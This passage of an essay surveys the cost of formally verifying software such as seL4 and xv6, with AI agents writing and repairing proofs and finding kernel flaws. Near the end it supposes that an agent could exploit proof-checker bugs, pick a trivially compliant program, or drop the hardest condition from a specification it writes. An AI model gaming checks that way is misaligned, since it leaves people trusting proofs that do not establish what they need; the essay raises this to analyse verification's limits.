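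Heiser's example is a published table that seemed to show great progress since seL4. It included the CertiKOS kernel, the SeKVM hypervisor, Microsoft's Ironclad and two systems he does not name. Those two use Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and Ironclad is written in Dafny. In both Verus and Dafny, programmers write specifications alongside the code and an SMT solver looks for the proof. For the other systems, people wrote the proofs step by step in a proof assistant.

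The table below uses Heiser's figures, in thousands of lines. The last column divides the proof by the square of the specification, which is a fairer measure if his rule holds:

| System | Who finds the proof steps | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | People | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
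| SeKVM | People | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Verus system 1 | Solver | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Verus system 2 | Solver | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

SeKVM needed a third as much proof as seL4 by the usual ratio, but slightly more by the last column. CertiKOS needed somewhat less than seL4 by the usual ratio, but seven times as much by the last column. The smaller Verus system needed a lot of proof by both measures, perhaps because every proof requires some basic work that makes up a larger share of the total when the system is tiny.

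The last column isn't a reliable ranking either. It covers only six systems, Matichuk and colleagues studied only proofs that people wrote, and a line of specification in one language may express more than a line in another. The low figures for Ironclad and the larger Verus system do fit the expectation that solvers save labour when they work. Heiser doubts that solvers can handle a specification as complex as seL4's.

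### Language models and seL4's proofs

seL4 is a convenient test for language models, because researchers can hide a proof that a person wrote, ask a model for a new one, and let Isabelle decide whether it is valid. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Its training data consisted of about 200,000 proof steps from seL4, each with an explanation of what the step achieved. On 660 theorems whose proofs it had not seen, the model succeeded with 51.67%. It received the exact statement of each theorem, along with relevant definitions and earlier lemmas.

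*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a small model with a search. The model generates 128 possible next steps, Isabelle runs them, and other tools discard any result for which they find a counterexample. The search then continues from the most promising results. If the search fails, the system tries to finish the proof with Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes problems to automatic solvers. The system proved 77.6% of about 2,800 theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It proved 69.8% of theorems from three parts of the seL4 project that were absent from its training data.

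These successes were mostly theorems with short proofs. The theorems the system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and it proved about a fifth of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

He and colleagues also report that their system saves 79.8% of experts' proof-writing effort. They estimated this in a simulation by giving the system the beginning of a human proof to finish. If it needed the first three lines of ten, they counted 70% of the effort as saved. But 77.6 of the 79.8 percentage points come from theorems the system proved without help, and a one-line proof counts as much as a hundred-line one. The 36.2% is probably a better guide to how much labour the system would save.

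Success rates from different papers are not comparable because the papers use different sets of theorems. An earlier method, Selene, proved 27.06% of 340 theorems, most of them fairly easy, but only 5.6% of those that He and colleagues used. *PROMISE* (2026) uses a third set, of 223 theorems.

In all these tests, people had already decided what to prove. The original seL4 team also had to find the kernel's invariants. A model given the right invariant and the lemmas that lead to it has a much easier task.

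### A whole kernel in 102 days

Newer AI agents, which can edit files and run a proof assistant for long periods, have done far more. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, about three-quarters as many as seL4, and was not designed for verification.

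The proof covers several things that seL4's proofs leave out, including boot code, several processor cores sharing one kernel, and a disk that accesses memory directly. It also applies to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The hardware part relies on a detailed model of RISC-V processors from the organisation that maintains the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own model of memory, devices and power failures.

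They report that the work took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. If both worked on nothing else, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for seL4. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of xv6. That ratio, the measure Heiser criticises, is more than twelve times seL4's even though the work took far less time, so it is a poor measure of cost once people no longer write the proofs.

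Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and were heavily involved in designing the specifications and the layers of the proof. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

The theorem is also weaker than seL4's in an important way, because it does not show that one process cannot learn another's data. The 102 days cover only people's time, not the price of running the agents. Even so, the result is strong evidence that AI has greatly reduced the cost of proof. Heiser wrote in his post on ratios that he did not expect anyone to soon verify a system truly like seL4 at much lower cost. The xv6 proof makes his expectation look doubtful, although xv6 differs too much from seL4 for the proof to refute it.

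There is less evidence for languages that rely on solvers. Willison (2025) mentions a JetBrains paper from March 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, gave promising results in Dafny, Verus and Nagini, a similar tool for Python. In Lean, the AI-written compression library described earlier shows that agents can produce verified code as well as proofs about existing code.

### Repairing a proof after a change

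Maintaining proofs may matter more than writing new ones, because developers keep changing their software. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes how a change to a verified garbage collector made its main invariant false. The collector, which finds memory that a program no longer needs, sorts objects by age and usually examines only the young ones.

The original proof assumed that programs never modify an object after creating it. An old object therefore could not point to a younger one, and the collector could safely ignore old objects when it cleared out young ones. The new version allows modification, so a program can make an old object x point to a young object y. A collector that ignores x may then reuse y's memory while the program still needs it. The new code prevents this by recording every such pointer in a list, which the collector also checks.

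OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed replacing the invariant "no old object points to a younger one" with "every pointer from an old object to a younger one is in the list". It wrote the formal definition and repaired much of the proof. Wang judged whether the new invariant was the right one.

After Rocq had accepted the main theorem, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained the old assumption, so the proofs were valid but did not apply to programs that used the new feature. Wang removed the assumption with Codex's help. He did not compare the time taken with an unaided expert's, so the case shows that an agent can help repair a large proof, but not how much labour it saves.

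The xv6 project is another sign that maintenance is getting easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich recently moved the entire 1.6-million-line development from the Rocq proof assistant to Lean, which few teams would have attempted by hand.

### What the checker cannot judge

Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that writing proofs has required years of training and much labour. In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, a newsletter about the same argument, he expects language models to remove this obstacle despite often producing plausible nonsense, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs.

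He and colleagues' model proposed 8,445 steps for one theorem about adding machine numbers. Of these, 44.2% led to a situation the search had already reached, and 52.3% of the remainder led to one with a counterexample. The bad suggestions wasted computing time, but because a checker verifies the proof, they could not make the final proof invalid. The checker does need strict settings, since Isabelle's "sorry" command lets people leave a gap in a proof. Zhang and colleagues counted a proof as successful only if it contained no such gaps.

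Bernstein (2026) remarks that people who trust their proof checkers have been "happily letting LLMs write proofs". He gives the example of HOL Light, which has survived especially thorough audits. The false proofs that Lean accepted in 2026 are a reason for some caution. Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof will also reward any trick that exploits a bug in the checker.

Kleppmann goes further and says that if AI proves its code correct, people can use the code without looking at it. That is true only if they have looked carefully at the specification. Heiser shows how easily a specification can go wrong, even for a function that sorts a list A of n whole numbers and returns a list R:

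| Specification | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| R has n elements, in increasing order | Ignore A and return 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1 |
| The same, and every element of R occurs in A | For the list 1, 0, 1, return 0, 0, 1 |
| The same, and every number occurs equally often in R and A | None |

It is easy to prove that the first program meets the first specification, and any checker would rightly accept the proof. An agent that has to produce both a program and a proof might even choose this program because it is the simplest one that meets the specification. If the agent also writes the specification, it can make its task easier by leaving out the condition that is hardest to prove.

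The main theorem about xv6 has a similar gap, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge. It states which outputs are allowed after someone types a command but does not require any output, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. They ran xv6 and saw that it does respond, which the 1.6 million lines of proof do not establish.

People can concentrate their effort on the specification. seL4's specification is only 3% as long as its handwritten proof. Reading a specification is still demanding, and Wang had to check both the theorem and the definitions it relied on. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, this kind of review will probably account for most of the remaining human effort.

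### AI that finds flaws

AI also makes it easier to find mistakes in unverified software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* describes Copy Fail, a logic error rather than a memory error, which had been in Linux since 2017. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it with an AI tool and reported it in March 2026.

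But AI review is no substitute for proof. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic's model Mythos found one flaw in a section of Linux code but missed a related one that a person later discovered. The missed flaw, Bad Epoll, was a use-after-free error that lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine. seL4's proof excludes errors of this type from the whole verified kernel.

Heiser warned in a 2022 post that machine learning would favour attackers, because they can choose where to attack while defenders must protect everything. He also thought defenders would still need people to repair each flaw. Coding agents have since weakened that part of his argument, but someone still has to test and install each repair, and a vehicle may go a long time between updates. Software without flaws is therefore more valuable than it was in 2022.

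Cheap searches will also shift attention to whatever the proofs leave out, which is where an AI agent found both bugs in the Lean compression library. The bugs that came to light during the verification of xv6 suggest other places where attackers might look:

| Location of the bug | Did a finished proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| The xv6 kernel itself (11 bugs) | No, the verification work uncovered them |
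| The standard model of RISC-V processors | No, proofs that use the model take it on trust |
| The tool that translates this model into Lean | No |

Some of the bugs in xv6 could crash the kernel. The error in the processor model is the most worrying, because every proof based on that model could have inherited it.

On a vehicle that runs seL4, device drivers are an obvious target. Galois has verified an existing Ethernet driver, written in C, with CN, a tool that matured during DARPA's PROVERS programme. According to the seL4 Summit abstract, the engineers replaced seL4's system calls with minimal specifications and worked out the device's behaviour from its data sheet. In another abstract, Liam Murphy of UNSW describes how his group avoids relying on data sheets by deriving specifications from the design files of the devices on its own open-source chip, which also reveals faults in the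 devices. Most manufacturers do not publish such files, so for their devices even a free and perfect proof writer would have to start from the data sheet.
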